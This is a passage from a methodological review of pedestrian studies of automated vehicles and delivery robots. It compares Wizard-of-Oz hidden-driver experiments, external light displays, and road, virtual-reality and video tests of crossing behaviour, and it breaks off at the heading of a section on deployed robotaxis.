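Most people (89%) noticed the lights, but 86% didn't think the signal was meant for them. Of the 137 people whose interpretations the researchers analysed, 52 had no idea what the lights meant, 30 took them for a warning and 22 thought of the police. Only 10 connected them with an automated or driverless vehicle. Even after the interviewers explained the signals, people rated them only 3.2 out of 7 for comprehensibility and 4.0 for usefulness.

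However, when the interviewers asked whether a light with that meaning would be useful in general, the average was 5.8. People seem to have liked the idea of a signal much more than the signal they saw. A company that asks only the general question could conclude that the public wants its lights, even though most people can't understand them.

Passers-by felt slightly safer when the van's driver was visible than when the driver was hidden. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046) and accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings. Hensch and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of believing that a vehicle drives itself, because the costume that hid the driver didn't convince everyone. In the hidden-driver condition, 59% thought the van was driving itself, but up to 31% may have thought so even when the driver was supposed to be visible.

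The researchers also measured how long people turned their heads towards the van. People did so for longer when it had flashing or sweeping lights than when it had no light, while a steady light made no detectable difference. Hiding the driver didn't have a significant effect either (p = 0.10). But the analysis covered only 389 of the 1,018 people whose heads were clearly visible, because it left out anyone who never looked at the van or never looked away. A light's most important effect might be to make people look who otherwise wouldn't have, and this analysis could miss that.

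### Do driverless cars need external displays?

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on external displays and found that researchers still disagree about whether cars need them. Critics argue that pedestrians already get what they need from the vehicle's movement, and that a display would compete for their attention and might lead them to rely on it too much. Supporters say that people want displays, that movement is easy to misread, and that a display can replace eye contact and convey more than whether a car will stop.

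Researchers get different answers partly because they measure different things. The street studies showed that people can cross in front of a stopped car that has no display. In Toyota City, people felt less safe and reported more hesitation when the car had neither a driver nor a display. In Chemnitz, people liked the idea of a light but not the lights on the van. These results are compatible, since a pedestrian may cross without help, feel uneasy about it, and welcome a signal they haven't seen yet.

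What participants know about a display also affects how they respond to it. In Chemnitz, participants got no explanation of the light. Some thought it meant a police car, and many others saw no meaning in it. Participants in Toyota City were told what the message meant, and most of their ratings were close to those for a waving driver. The studies used different displays, so comparing them doesn't show how much an explanation adds. But a company introducing an abstract light should expect reactions more like those in Chemnitz at first. A study that trains its participants will tend to show how the display performs once the public has learned it.

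Results also vary with the setting. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier review in which virtual-reality studies gave clear, positive results for displays, while physical prototypes and Wizard-of-Oz studies gave more mixed ones. Laboratory studies tend to measure reaction time and accuracy, whereas studies in real traffic often rely on ratings, so reviewers can't easily tell whether the setting or the measure explains the difference in results. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle’s Driving* reports that people took different times to recognise the same car's intention in different kinds of study, which adds to the difficulty.

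A display can also make an encounter worse. In *Study in the Hi-Drive project* (2025), a virtual-reality experiment by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), pedestrians felt unsafe when a vehicle signalled that it would stop but drove on. An instruction to cross is particularly risky when several people are waiting, because it may not be right for all of them. Tran and colleagues found broad agreement among earlier reviews that a display should describe what the vehicle is doing and leave the decision to the pedestrian.

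They suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with questions about when displays help, whom they help and which designs work. They expect displays to be most useful in ambiguous encounters and shared spaces, and perhaps for children, older adults and people with disabilities. They point out that turn signals and brake lights were once optional additions to hand signals. But those lights took decades to become familiar, and every manufacturer now uses them in much the same way.

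The evidence so far doesn't show that a car needs a display to give way at an ordinary crossing. The case for a display is stronger when the car's movement doesn't give pedestrians the information they need. They can't tell from a stationary car how long it will wait, for example, which is the problem the Toyota City display addressed. But researchers should compare a display with the best alternative, which may be to brake earlier and stop further back. They could test early and late braking, each with and without a display, and measure how soon people set off and how often they do so when the car isn't going to stop. If early braking saves as much time as the display and causes no more mistakes, a manufacturer could change the braking software instead of adding a display.

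## Staged and commercial robots on pavements

In staged studies of pavement robots, the wizard steers by remote control from a bench or a nearby building, so nobody has to hide inside the robot. The robot moves at walking pace or slower, so pedestrians risk little if they block it, touch it or push it along. Studies of staged cars mostly measure who goes first, but studies of staged robots can also show whether people play with the robot, help it or ignore it.

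### Steering from a distance

Yang, Mok and colleagues (2015) describe an early case in *Experiences Developing Socially Acceptable Interactions for a Robotic Trash Barrel*. They mounted a rubbish bin on a small wheeled base and steered it among people eating lunch at Stanford. The operator drove it with a keyboard while watching pictures from two cameras on the bin. The pictures and key presses travelled through a server, which was linked to the bin by WiFi. At an indoor café, the operator had only these pictures. When the robot was in a courtyard, he sat on the third floor of an adjacent building and could sometimes see it directly.

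Any delay in this loop limits how fast the robot can safely go. If the pictures take 0.3 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers half a metre before it responds, even if the operator reacts instantly.

Researchers later steered two similar bins around public squares in Manhattan and Brooklyn for a total of 20 hours, according to *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024). *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) covers 274 interactions recorded over 10 hours in Manhattan. One girl dropped her rubbish in, saw the robot hesitate because of a technical delay and asked "No?" Other people took a wobble on bumpy ground for a "yes". To explain such reactions, researchers need a record of how the robot moved as well as of the operator's commands.

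An operator who can see the robot directly avoids the camera delay but is easier to spot. According to *SSUP-HRI* (2024), which describes the Manhattan data, the operators always kept the robots in sight for safety. They hid their controllers, or wore sunglasses so that people couldn't tell where they were looking.

### Clumsy steering can help the deception

At the Stanford café, 28 people commented on whether the robot bin was autonomous, and 16 of them (57%) thought it was. Many gave its clumsiness as the reason, because they expected a human operator to steer between the chairs without hitting them. People who saw it move smoothly tended to suspect remote control. A wizard's skilled driving may therefore make people suspect an operator, but clumsy driving changes the behaviour they are responding to.

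Yang and colleagues tested clumsiness in one courtyard session by having the robot deliberately bump into chairs and get stuck. Ten of 18 parties described the encounter positively, compared with 18 of 22 in a session where the robot faced people and wiggled without struggling. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Eight of the ten parties who liked the struggling robot also helped it, for example by moving chairs, and bystanders rescued it all three times it fell into a sunken area.

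Whether people suspected a human operator may also have affected how they responded. In the session where the robot struggled, seven parties had rubbish to throw away. The five that thought the robot was autonomous gave it their rubbish, while the two that suspected an operator attributed the bumping to malice and kept theirs. Seven parties are too few to establish the effect.

### A wheelchair that drove itself

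For *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians in Interactions with an Automated Vehicle*, Liu, Hirayama and colleagues (2020) used a robotic wheelchair in Nagoya. It followed set routes by itself and braked for anything within half a metre of its front. It couldn't recognise pedestrians or give way to them, so an experimenter secretly stopped it by remote control when necessary. The researchers told participants that the wheelchair made these decisions itself and that the remote control was for returning it to its starting point.

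Ten people in their twenties walked through a space shared with the wheelchair, which crossed their path, came towards them or took a route where they didn't meet. Its top speed was 1 metre per second. In the first 20 trials an experimenter rode in the wheelchair and steered with a joystick. In the next 20 it drove itself with nobody aboard. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and after each trial they rated how well they had understood what the wheelchair was going to do.

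Nine of the ten participants looked at the wheelchair for longer when it drove itself. A split that uneven among ten people would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02). Participants also found its intentions harder to understand when it drove itself. The less they understood, the longer they tended to look, and this correlation was stronger in the automated trials (−0.53) than with a rider aboard (−0.19). Most participants said they had paid little attention to the ridden wheelchair because its driver would avoid them anyway.

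The two conditions differed in how the wheelchair was driven, whether it had a rider and when the trials took place. An empty wheelchair moving by itself is a less familiar sight than an occupied one, and Liu and colleagues accept that curiosity may explain some of the looking. If novelty was the cause, people should have looked less in the last few automated trials than in the first few, which the researchers could check in their existing data. They could also have put a passenger in the self-driving wheelchair to separate the effect of automation from that of an empty seat.

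They suggest that a vehicle could treat a long look as a sign that a pedestrian is confused and needs clearer information. But the correlation between rated understanding and looking time was −0.53, so understanding accounts for only about 28% of the variation in looking time. A robot that followed this rule would often give explanations to people who were curious, not confused.

### A delivery robot that asked for help

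In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) staged a robot that appeared not to know what to do. They built a white box about 60 centimetres high, put an "on delivery" sign on it and drove it up to a puddle full of leaves on a Sydney campus. A pair of lenses then flipped open. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw a picture with the puddle highlighted and a request for help.

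The robot needed two wizards. One drove it, opened its lenses and later waved a small flag on top of it. The other listened to passers-by over a video call and changed the text on the screen. When somebody said it was safe to continue, the first wizard drove the robot on, which often delighted the people watching.

In 15.5 hours at three places on the campus, the researchers counted 29 episodes in which passers-by helped, 12 involving one person and 17 involving a group. Their estimates of foot traffic, multiplied by the hours spent at each place, imply that about 13,200 people went past, or roughly 455 for each episode. The true rate of helping was somewhat higher, because the robot spent part of the time driving back to its starting point. Still, most people walked past without noticing the robot. Adding the flag made little difference, and a beep added later drew more glances but not much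 more help.

The team interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had noticed it but moved on. Of those 21, nine hadn't realised that it needed help and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to somebody else or because they felt unqualified. Some passers-by looked around for the person in charge, and a few spotted the wizards during a pilot run. A robot that looks abandoned can therefore put people off helping because they suspect, correctly, that somebody is nearby.

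Yu and colleagues argue that few people gave up once they had looked through the lenses. The evidence for this is weak, because they defined an episode as one in which somebody assisted the robot, so anyone who looked and left would not have counted. Their findings on trust have a similar problem. Ten helpers said they trusted the robot more afterwards and only one trusted it less, but they had all chosen to help and had then watched the robot respond.

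### Commercial robots in Seoul and at an airport

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed commercial delivery robots on foot through two districts of Seoul, spending a week in each. They chose places where the robots had operated for more than a year, so that novelty would affect people's reactions less. Their paper is mainly about the method, and they call the findings partial.

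People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside. When a person blocked the path, the robot sounded a horn or played a recorded request to pass. In the busier district, almost nobody stopped to look, and hurrying pedestrians often noticed the knee-high machines only just in time to avoid them. In the quieter district, people watched the robots, fiddled with their antennas and opened the food compartments of parked ones.

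Reactions also changed during the day. Office workers treated the robots as a nuisance on their way to lunch, but on the way back some patted them and said "Oh, it's here again!" People who worked on the street all day seemed untroubled by them. Observing people only before lunch would have overstated how much the public disliked the robots.

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, similarly concluded from video that delivery robots get through because the people around them make room. The most common responses ranged from brief adjustments to virtually ignoring the robot. Reeves, in *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public*, contrasts these ordinary encounters with the vandalism and rescues from snow that attract media attention and that earlier researchers had focused on.

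For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two commercial cleaning robots for six hours in a European airport. In one clip, a robot stopped in the path of two groups of travellers, who also stopped. When they began to walk around it, it started again, and a mother had to pull her child along to get past. Another robot headed into a café queue, waited while people made room, and then went round them. In a third encounter, a robot got stuck at a gate among passengers leaving a plane, and a cleaning supervisor drove it away.

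The researchers selected clips that showed problems clearly, so the clips can't be used to estimate how often such problems happen. They note that the robots mostly avoided collisions and that the delays were short. But the clips show a kind of failure that a wizard might not think to imitate, since most people would recognise a queue and steer around it.

### What the staged robots got right

Most people also ignored the staged robot in Sydney, although the team knew of no other mobile robots working in the region and had expected theirs to attract more interest. Familiarity therefore can't be the only reason people in Seoul walked past the commercial robots. Cheon and Shin didn't observe the same streets when the robots first arrived, so their study can't show how much a year of exposure changed people's reactions.

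Staged studies seem less reliable at predicting who gives way. The operators in Manhattan had instructions to keep their robots socially appropriate, avoid running into people and respond to requests. They could see a person's hesitation or outstretched hand and adjust. With the commercial robots, pedestrians did most of the adjusting. A considerate wizard can therefore make sharing a pavement look easier than it is. Riek's guidelines would require researchers to report which cues the wizard was responding to.

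People help both staged and commercial robots, but the rates aren't comparable. Yu and colleagues cite reports of pedestrians pushing commercial delivery robots through heavy snow. In their own study, they repeatedly staged a robot getting stuck at a harmless puddle. At the airport and in the busier part of Seoul, employees were close enough to deal with problems, so bystanders had less reason to step in.

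The largest gap in the staged studies is how people respond to a robot they meet repeatedly. One woman at Stanford ignored the bin partly because she had seen it the week before, but a few lunchtimes of observation can't show how people would respond after a year of deliveries. Staged studies also can't show how a robot fits into local working life. In Seoul, for example, restaurant staff loaded the robots, and some of the staff preferred them to human couriers.

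Other differences rule out a direct comparison of numbers. The bins approached seated people and invited them to use a service, while a delivery robot usually just needs to get past people. An airport has no kerbs or traffic, and its crowds vary with flight times. Participants in Nagoya knew they were in an experiment, and each took part in about 40 trials. None of these studies put a commercial robot and a staged copy on the same pavement, so they can't establish absolute or relative predictive validity.

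Commercial robots may also rely on human help. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin watched an operator follow a delivery robot from a distance and hide in a shop when the customer came out. Other companies have supervisors in control rooms who make decisions that the software can't. A researcher who films a commercial robot hesitating and then moving off should therefore ask the company whether software or a person made that decision before using the clip to judge a Wizard-of-Oz study.

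## The same crossing tested on the road, in virtual reality and on video

Researchers have compared road, virtual-reality and video tests for cars, a comparison that is missing for pavement robots. They showed people the same car approaching in each setting and checked whether their responses agreed. If the responses do agree, researchers could often do without the hidden driver, the costume and the closed road, since a headset study fits in an office and repeats every approach exactly.

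### One approach shown in four settings

In *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving*, Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler tested four driving profiles in Germany. Thirty-four people stood beside a test track as a BMW approached with its driver hidden under a seat cover and signs identifying it as an automated test vehicle. Another 37 saw a virtual BMW through a headset, and 46 others watched videos on a screen, some of the real car and some of the virtual scene. Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues (2020) reprinted the paper in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*.

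The car always came from the left at 28.5 km/h. Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they knew whether it would let them go first. The hidden driver then returned to his original speed on the road, the simulation stopped in virtual reality, or the video disappeared. Participants said what they had expected the car to do and whether they would have crossed at that moment.

In the clear yielding version, the car began to slow gently 40 metres away and stopped 7.4 metres short of the pedestrian. In the ambiguous yielding version, it kept its speed until 14.8 metres away, then braked hard and stopped 4.3 metres short. The clear non-yielding car drove past at a constant speed. The ambiguous non-yielding car began slowing 40 metres away, as if to stop, dropped to 13 km/h and sped up again 7.4 metres from the pedestrian.

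Each ambiguous profile therefore began like the clear profile with the opposite outcome. A car at 28.5 km/h takes 3.2 seconds to get from 40 metres away to 14.8 metres away, so anyone who answered in that time could not have told the late-braking car from one that wasn't going to stop.

The table shows how often people misread each profile.

| Driving profile | Hidden-driver car | Headset | Video of hidden-driver car | Video of virtual car |
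|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding, clear | 0.0% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Yielding, ambiguous | 77.4% | 29.7% | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Not yielding, clear | 3.2% | 2.7% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Not yielding, ambiguous | 71.0% | 40.5% | 31.7% | 27.9% |

### Testing the numbers for absolute and relative validity

If we take the hidden-driver car as the standard for now, the other settings lack absolute validity. The ambiguous yielding profile misled 77.4% of people on the track and 29.7% in the headset, a difference of 48 percentage points. The track figure comes from 62 answers by 31 people, because each person saw every profile twice and the researchers excluded three people who had misunderstood the task. Even if we count those answers as only 31, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 27 to 69 points.

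Relative validity depends on which comparison the researcher makes. In every setting, people misread the ambiguous version of a profile far more often than the clear one. The smallest difference was 24 percentage points, for the non-yielding car in the video of the hidden-driver car. A designer who only wanted to know whether a driving style was confusing would have got the right answer from any of the four settings.

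But the results differed on which of the two ambiguous styles was worse. On the track, the yielding car, which braked late, misled slightly more people than the non-yielding one. In the headset the order was reversed, and on video the yielding car was worse by 30 points or more. The reversal is weak evidence, because the two styles differed by only four answers both in the headset and on the track, but the large difference on video is harder to dismiss as chance. A designer relying on the videos would fix the yielding car first, although the track results suggest that both styles need fixing about equally.

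Age differences between the groups could explain part of this. The average age was 41 at the track, 27 in the headset group and 31 in the video group. If older people misread cars more often, that alone would have led to more errors at the track. But age can't explain all of it, because the video group misread the ambiguous yielding car twice as often as the headset group, despite being almost as young.

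The same people watched both videos, and they misread the filmed car and the computer-generated one at similar rates. The headset group saw the same computer-generated car but misread its ambiguous yielding profile 30% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it on video. The realism of the picture therefore seems to matter less than whether people see the car at its true size and in depth, or on a monitor. However, the headset and video groups were different people, so this is not a clean test.

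### People decided at different times

The misreading rates also depend on how long people watched. Almost nobody at the track waited until the car had stopped or driven past before pressing the button, but many did in the other settings, especially when the car's behaviour was ambiguous. Of the people who correctly read the ambiguous yielding profile, 9 of 21 wearing the headset waited for the car to stop, as did 11 of 15 watching video of the hidden-driver car and 14 of 16 watching video of the virtual car.

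A person who waits until the car has stopped isn't predicting anything, so the following rates count only correct answers given before the stop. For this profile, the success rate was 23% at the track (14 of 62), 10% with the first video (4 of 39), 5% with the second (2 of 44) and at least 32% in the headset (12 of 37). Deciding while the car was still moving was therefore harder on video than at the track, although the table, which includes later answers, makes the videos look slightly easier.

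Waiting for the car to stop also distorts intention recognition time, which the researchers measured from the moment the car was 40 metres away. With steady braking, a car with the clear yielding profile would take about 8.2 seconds from that point to stop, and one with the ambiguous, late-braking profile about 5.8 seconds. Someone who always waits for the stop will therefore seem to recognise the ambiguous profile faster. In the video of the virtual car, the typical recognition time was slightly shorter for the ambiguous profile (5.5 seconds against 5.6). In the video of the hidden-driver car, it was longer (6.5 seconds against 5.3). Recognition times for the two profiles didn't differ significantly at the track or in the headset.

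When the car didn't yield, people took longer to recognise the ambiguous profile in all four settings. At the track the typical time rose from 3.3 to 4.6 seconds, and in the headset from 3.8 to 5.3. Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler warn against comparing times between settings, because they did not synchronise the clocks in the same way in each. They also counted only correct answers, and few people at the track read the ambiguous profiles correctly, so the comparison there is based on 11 people.

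### Two errors that cancel out

The settings seem to produce similar rates of the most dangerous mistake, stepping out in front of a car that isn't going to stop. When the ambiguous non-yielding car approached, 22.6% of people at the track said they would have crossed because they thought it was yielding. The figure was 22.0% for the video of the same car and about 16% for the virtual car, both in the headset and on video.

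The match between the track and its video is less reassuring when we split it into two steps. At the track, 71% misread the car, and 32% of those people said they would have crossed. On video, only 32% misread it, but 69% of those would have crossed. Multiplying the two steps gives almost the same answer in both settings:

track: 0.71 × 0.32 = 0.23

video: 0.32 × 0.69 = 0.22

People on video misread the car less often than people on the track, but were more willing to cross when they did misread it. If a manufacturer made the car's movement clearer and halved the share of people who misread it, the predicted number of dangerous crossings would fall by half in both settings. If the manufacturer instead taught people to wait when in doubt, the predicted benefit would be much larger on video than on the track because of that greater willingness to cross.

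Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler conclude that virtual reality underestimates the risk of a collision. The 6-point difference between the track and the headset is too small to support this, because the headset figure comes from six people and its 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 31%.

### Pressing a button and stepping into the road

In a separate set of encounters, the headset group also walked into the virtual road when they thought they could cross, which would have been unsafe at the track. Half of the group did this before the button-pressing task and half afterwards.

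Participants made far fewer mistakes when they walked. The error rate fell from 29.7% to 2.7% for the ambiguous yielding profile and from 40.5% to 5.4% for the ambiguous non-yielding profile. The people, the headset and the car's movements stayed the same, so the drop came from the choice of measure. It was larger than the change in error rate between the track and the headset for the non-yielding car.

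Participants were more accurate when they walked than when they pressed a button because they took longer. With the clear yielding car, they typically pressed the button after 4.5 seconds but crossed a line about a metre in front of them after 7.2 seconds. Walking the metre accounts for about 0.7 seconds of the difference. People seem to have used the other 2 seconds to decide what the car was doing and check that they were right. With the late-braking car, they typically crossed the line after 6.9 seconds, by which time the car had probably stopped.

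Participants were told to press the button as early as possible, so a press records their first opinion. Button presses can show whether a driving style is misleading, but they are a poor estimate of how many people will step in front of a car. In virtual reality, 15 of the 37 people misread the ambiguous non-yielding car by button press, 6 said they would have crossed and 2 walked in front of it. At the track, 71% of the answers were wrong but nobody crossed, so we don't know how many people would have walked in front of the car there. The same caution applies to the Gothenburg and Delft studies, where people only signalled their intentions.

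### A real automated car and its digital copy

In an experiment at the University of Alcalá in Spain, 18 people crossed in front of a car driven by software rather than a hidden person (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024, *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction*). They also crossed a digital copy of the same crosswalk in a virtual reality headset. Because the same people did both, age differences between groups could not affect the comparison. Everyone also walked across instead of pressing a button.

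Participants stood with their backs to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 metres away. It was travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, and slowed at either 0.9 or 1.8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

gentle braking: 8.33² / (2 × 0.9) = 39 metres

later braking: 8.33² / (2 × 1.8) = 19 metres

With gentle braking, the car began to slow almost as soon as the pedestrian turned round. With later braking, it kept its speed for another 2.5 seconds. The researchers call the later braking "aggressive", but it was much milder than the late braking in the German study, which reached 4.1 metres per second squared. The results therefore don't show how people respond to a car that stops abruptly.

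In half the encounters, a light strip on the car's front bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green when it slowed down. The car always stopped in the main trials, but participants didn't know it would. Before those trials, they had watched it drive through the crosswalk without stopping.

### More caution without any danger

In Alcalá, people were more careful in a headset than on the road, even though the virtual car could not hit them. They looked at the virtual car for longer than the real one in all four combinations of braking and display, mostly after they had decided to cross. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest that curiosity explains some of the extra looking. Half of the participants had never used a headset before.

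When the display was off, people also let the car come closer in virtual reality than on the road before they set out. Because the car was coming to a stop, the shorter distance means that they waited for more proof that it was stopping, not that they were bolder. When the display was on, the difference between the road and virtual reality was no longer statistically significant.

The ratings followed a similar pattern. Without the display, people felt less safe in virtual reality than on the road, and the difference was clear with gentle braking but less clear with later braking. With the display, they felt about equally safe in both settings. They also walked more slowly in virtual reality in most conditions. With gentle braking and the display on, they averaged 3.3 strides on the road and 2.5 in virtual reality during the four seconds around the decision. With later braking and no display,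 they averaged 2.3 in both.

Martín Serrano and colleagues combined the tests of distance, waiting time, perceived safety and perceived harshness of the braking, and reported more than 99% certainty that people were more cautious in virtual reality when the display was off. That figure is too high because their method assumes that the four tests are independent. The longer someone waits, the closer the car almost inevitably gets, so distance and waiting time largely measure the same behaviour. The separate results for distance still support the conclusion (p-values of 0.002 and 0.007).

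Virtual reality reproduced the effect of braking more reliably than the effect of the display. Both on the road and in virtual reality, people started crossing when the car was further away if it braked gently. With gentle braking, the display made people start earlier in both settings, but with later braking it did so only in virtual reality. A company that tested its display only in a headset might conclude that it makes up for late braking, which the road results don't support.

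With 18 people, the road experiment could have missed a real effect of the display. But *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports the larger road study with 32 people, reached the same result. That study measured how far away the car was when the pedestrian entered its lane, a moment that is easier to identify on video than a decision. The display increased that distance when the car braked gently but had no detectable effect when it braked later.

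The larger study also shows why ratings can't replace this measurement. After each encounter, people rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would stop for them. The published counts give the following averages:

| | Display off | Display on |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Later braking | 4.7 | 5.3 |

People were equally confident in the gently braking car without a display and the later-braking car with one, but they stepped in front of the gently braking car when it was significantly further away. The display made people feel better about late braking but didn't make them cross any earlier. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference in when they crossed.

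The virtual display may have had more influence because it stood out more. Participants rated it as more helpful than the real one when the car braked gently, and Martín Serrano and colleagues propose adjusting its brightness to match the real display. The simulator also ran at only 15 to 20 frames per second, which may have made the car's movement harder to judge and the colour of the lights more useful. A faster computer and a dimmer display might remove much of the difference, so these results don't apply to every headset.

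### Test track, projection room and headset

Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, compared simulators with a test track, using ordinary cars that didn't stop. They tested 30 people on a track near Munich, 30 in a room with the street projected onto its walls, and 30 wearing a headset. Two cars drove past at 30 or 50 km/h, one to five seconds apart, and participants stepped forward if they thought they could cross between them.

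People accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track, 45.0% in the projection room and 36.0% in the headset. In all three settings, they accepted longer gaps more often. The overall rate in the projection room was close to that on the track, but people there started about half a second later for a typical gap. On the track, people usually started before the first car had passed them, whereas in both simulators they tended to wait until it was level with them or had passed.

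That delay matters for safety. The researchers calculated from each person's walking speed that the second car would have hit them in 3.8% of the accepted crossings on the track, 2.8% in the headset and 11.5% in the projection room. The projection room therefore overestimated the danger threefold, even though its users accepted almost the same share of gaps as people on the track. The room had no picture on the floor, so cars disappeared as they passed in front of the participant, which may explain some of the late starts.

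Schneider and colleagues also report that people accepted gaps in front of faster cars more readily in the two simulators but not on the track. Petzoldt's participants made the same error on video. When the gap in seconds is the same, a car at 50 km/h is further away than one at 30 km/h, so the error suggests that people in a simulator judge distance better than speed. However, people on the track showed a tendency in the same direction, and the confidence intervals for all three settings overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't establish that the effect is absent on the road.

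Adjusting the results for how participants said they would behave in real traffic would have widened the differences between the settings. Those on the track, who had accepted the most gaps, thought they would take more risks there, while those in the simulators tended to think they would be more careful.

### Slower decisions can look cautious or bold

Earlier comparisons seem to contradict each other. Schneider and colleagues cite one study in which fewer people intended to cross in virtual reality than on a real street, and another, by Feldstein and Dyszak, in which people accepted shorter gaps in a headset. Participants in the second study had to step back at the last moment when they could still have crossed, which they did when the car was about 2 seconds away in the headset and 2.8 seconds away in reality.

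Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality take longer to make any decision, which would explain both results. Suppose a headset delays every decision by 0.8 seconds. A person who has to step back when a car is 2.8 seconds away will do so when it is 2 seconds away, and will look reckless. A person who has to step forward will start 0.8 seconds late, and the same delay will make them look careful.

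Slower decisions in the headset may also explain some results from the two studies of yielding cars. In Alcalá, they would explain why the car was closer when people set out. In the German study, they would explain some of the low misreading rates, because a person who answers later has seen more of the car's movement. If this is right, researchers could estimate the delay with a simple task in both settings and allow for it. Nobody seems to have shown that such a correction works, and the delay may grow when it is harder to tell what the car will do.

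*Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators* (Maruhn, 2022) found that people in a headset accepted shorter gaps when they could see a virtual body in place of their own. People also tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality, although walking around can reduce this error. Maruhn tested headsets, augmented reality and a cheap cardboard viewer that participants used at home, and none had absolute validity. This isn't fully independent confirmation of Schneider and colleagues' results, because they used test-track data that had already been the comparison for the augmented-reality study.

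### Which measures carry over from one setting to another

The table shows how closely each measure matched results from the road or test track. "Same direction" means relative validity, and "same numbers" means absolute validity.

| Measure | Same direction? | Same numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of ambiguous compared with clear driving | Yes, in the headset and on video | No |
| Which ambiguous profile misleads more people | Uncertain in the headset; exaggerated on video | No |
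| Ratings of how well and how safely the car drove | Yes, in the headset and on video | Not consistently |
| Time to recognise a car that won't yield | Yes, in the headset and on video | Not comparable |
| Time to recognise a car that will yield | No consistent effect | Not comparable |
| Certainty about the car's intention | Not shown | Not shown |
| Distance at crossing with gentle compared with later braking | Yes, in the headset | No when the display was off |
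| Effect of a display on distance when the car brakes later | No | No |
| Acceptance of longer compared with shorter gaps | Yes, in both simulators | Close in the projection room; no in the headset |

Results carry over best when the conditions compared differ greatly, such as clear and misleading driving. Neither kind of validity was found for the time taken to recognise a yielding car, for certainty, or for the benefit of a display when the car brakes later. The only significant difference in certainty between clear and ambiguous driving was at the track when the car didn't yield, where participants were much less sure about the ambiguous driving. Participants wearing the headset were slightly more sure about it, perhaps because many had waited to see the car drive past.

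Some of the "no" entries may reflect small samples. Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler acknowledge that they should have used equivalence tests, but their data did not meet the requirements. An engineer who needs absolute times or distances should therefore not take them from a headset or a video, even for measures that showed no significant difference.

### The hidden-driver car as the standard

Every comparison in the German study uses the hidden-driver car as the benchmark. Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler say they assume it is the most realistic because it is the closest to reality. That is plausible for what people see and hear, since the car is real, full-sized and audible. It is less obvious for how the car moves. Fuest and colleagues had found that the driver could not repeat a driving profile exactly, whereas the virtual car followed the same programmed path every time.

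Participants at the track also stood beside a car with signs that labelled it as automated. The virtual car had no such signs. None of the five questions participants answered after each encounter was about who or what they thought was driving. Some may have suspected a hidden driver, and their answers would then partly describe how people interpret human driving.

The choice of standard can change which method looks better. The ambiguous yielding profile misled 77% of people with the hidden-driver car and 30% in the headset. If a car driven by software along the same path misled fewer than about 54% of people, the midpoint of those figures, the headset result would be closer to the truth, and otherwise the hidden-driver result would be. We can't tell from the German study which is the case, so it measures agreement between methods, not the predictive validity of any of them.

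The Alcalá experiment used a self-driving car, which the German one lacked, and had no hidden driver. Its road test is also an imperfect standard, because the software always braked at a preset distance and stopped whether or not the pedestrian crossed, whereas a driverless taxi has to respond to people. A backup driver sat behind the wheel, and participants had heard that this person would intervene only if a serious accident was imminent. That may have made them bolder on the road than they would have been with an empty car.

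Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler suggest adding a programmable vehicle to the comparison. Researchers could go further and use a single car, with software following the planned profile on half of the approaches and a driver in a seat costume trying to follow it on the other half. The driver would stay in the seat throughout so that the car always looked the same, and neither the participants nor the people analysing the data would know whether the software or the driver was in control. A log of the car's speed would show where the two kinds of driving differed.

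Such an experiment would show how much the wizard's driving contributes to the results, but it would need to be larger than any of the studies compared here. Researchers would need about 115 people in each condition, if each person gave one answer, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a misreading rate of 77% from one of 60%.

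## Whether staged studies predicted behaviour around deployed driverless vehicles

In 2016, Habibovic and colleagues couldn't prove that their hidden-driver methods were valid because they had no real systems for comparison, but researchers now do. By 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta, according to a company figure in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Commercial driverless taxis also operate in Guangzhou, China.

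### What the staged studies led people to expect

Staged studies rarely made numerical forecasts. Rothenbücher and colleagues came closest when they concluded that most pedestrians would behave normally around a driverless car. Their trials also suggested that odd movements confuse people more than an empty seat does. Moore and colleagues recorded griefing, which suggested that some people would test or abuse the cars, and a later experiment with drivers suggested that others would exploit the cars' caution. We can check whether people react in these ways to real robotaxis, but not whether they do so as often as the staged studies implied.

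Researchers also disagreed about whether people would cross as usual. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) contrasts the Stanford and Delft findings with those from Gothenburg, where pedestrians were uneasy, and concludes that there was no consensus. Because the results differ, some staged study will seem to have predicted whatever pedestrians do around robotaxis.

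### What people who live with robotaxis say they do

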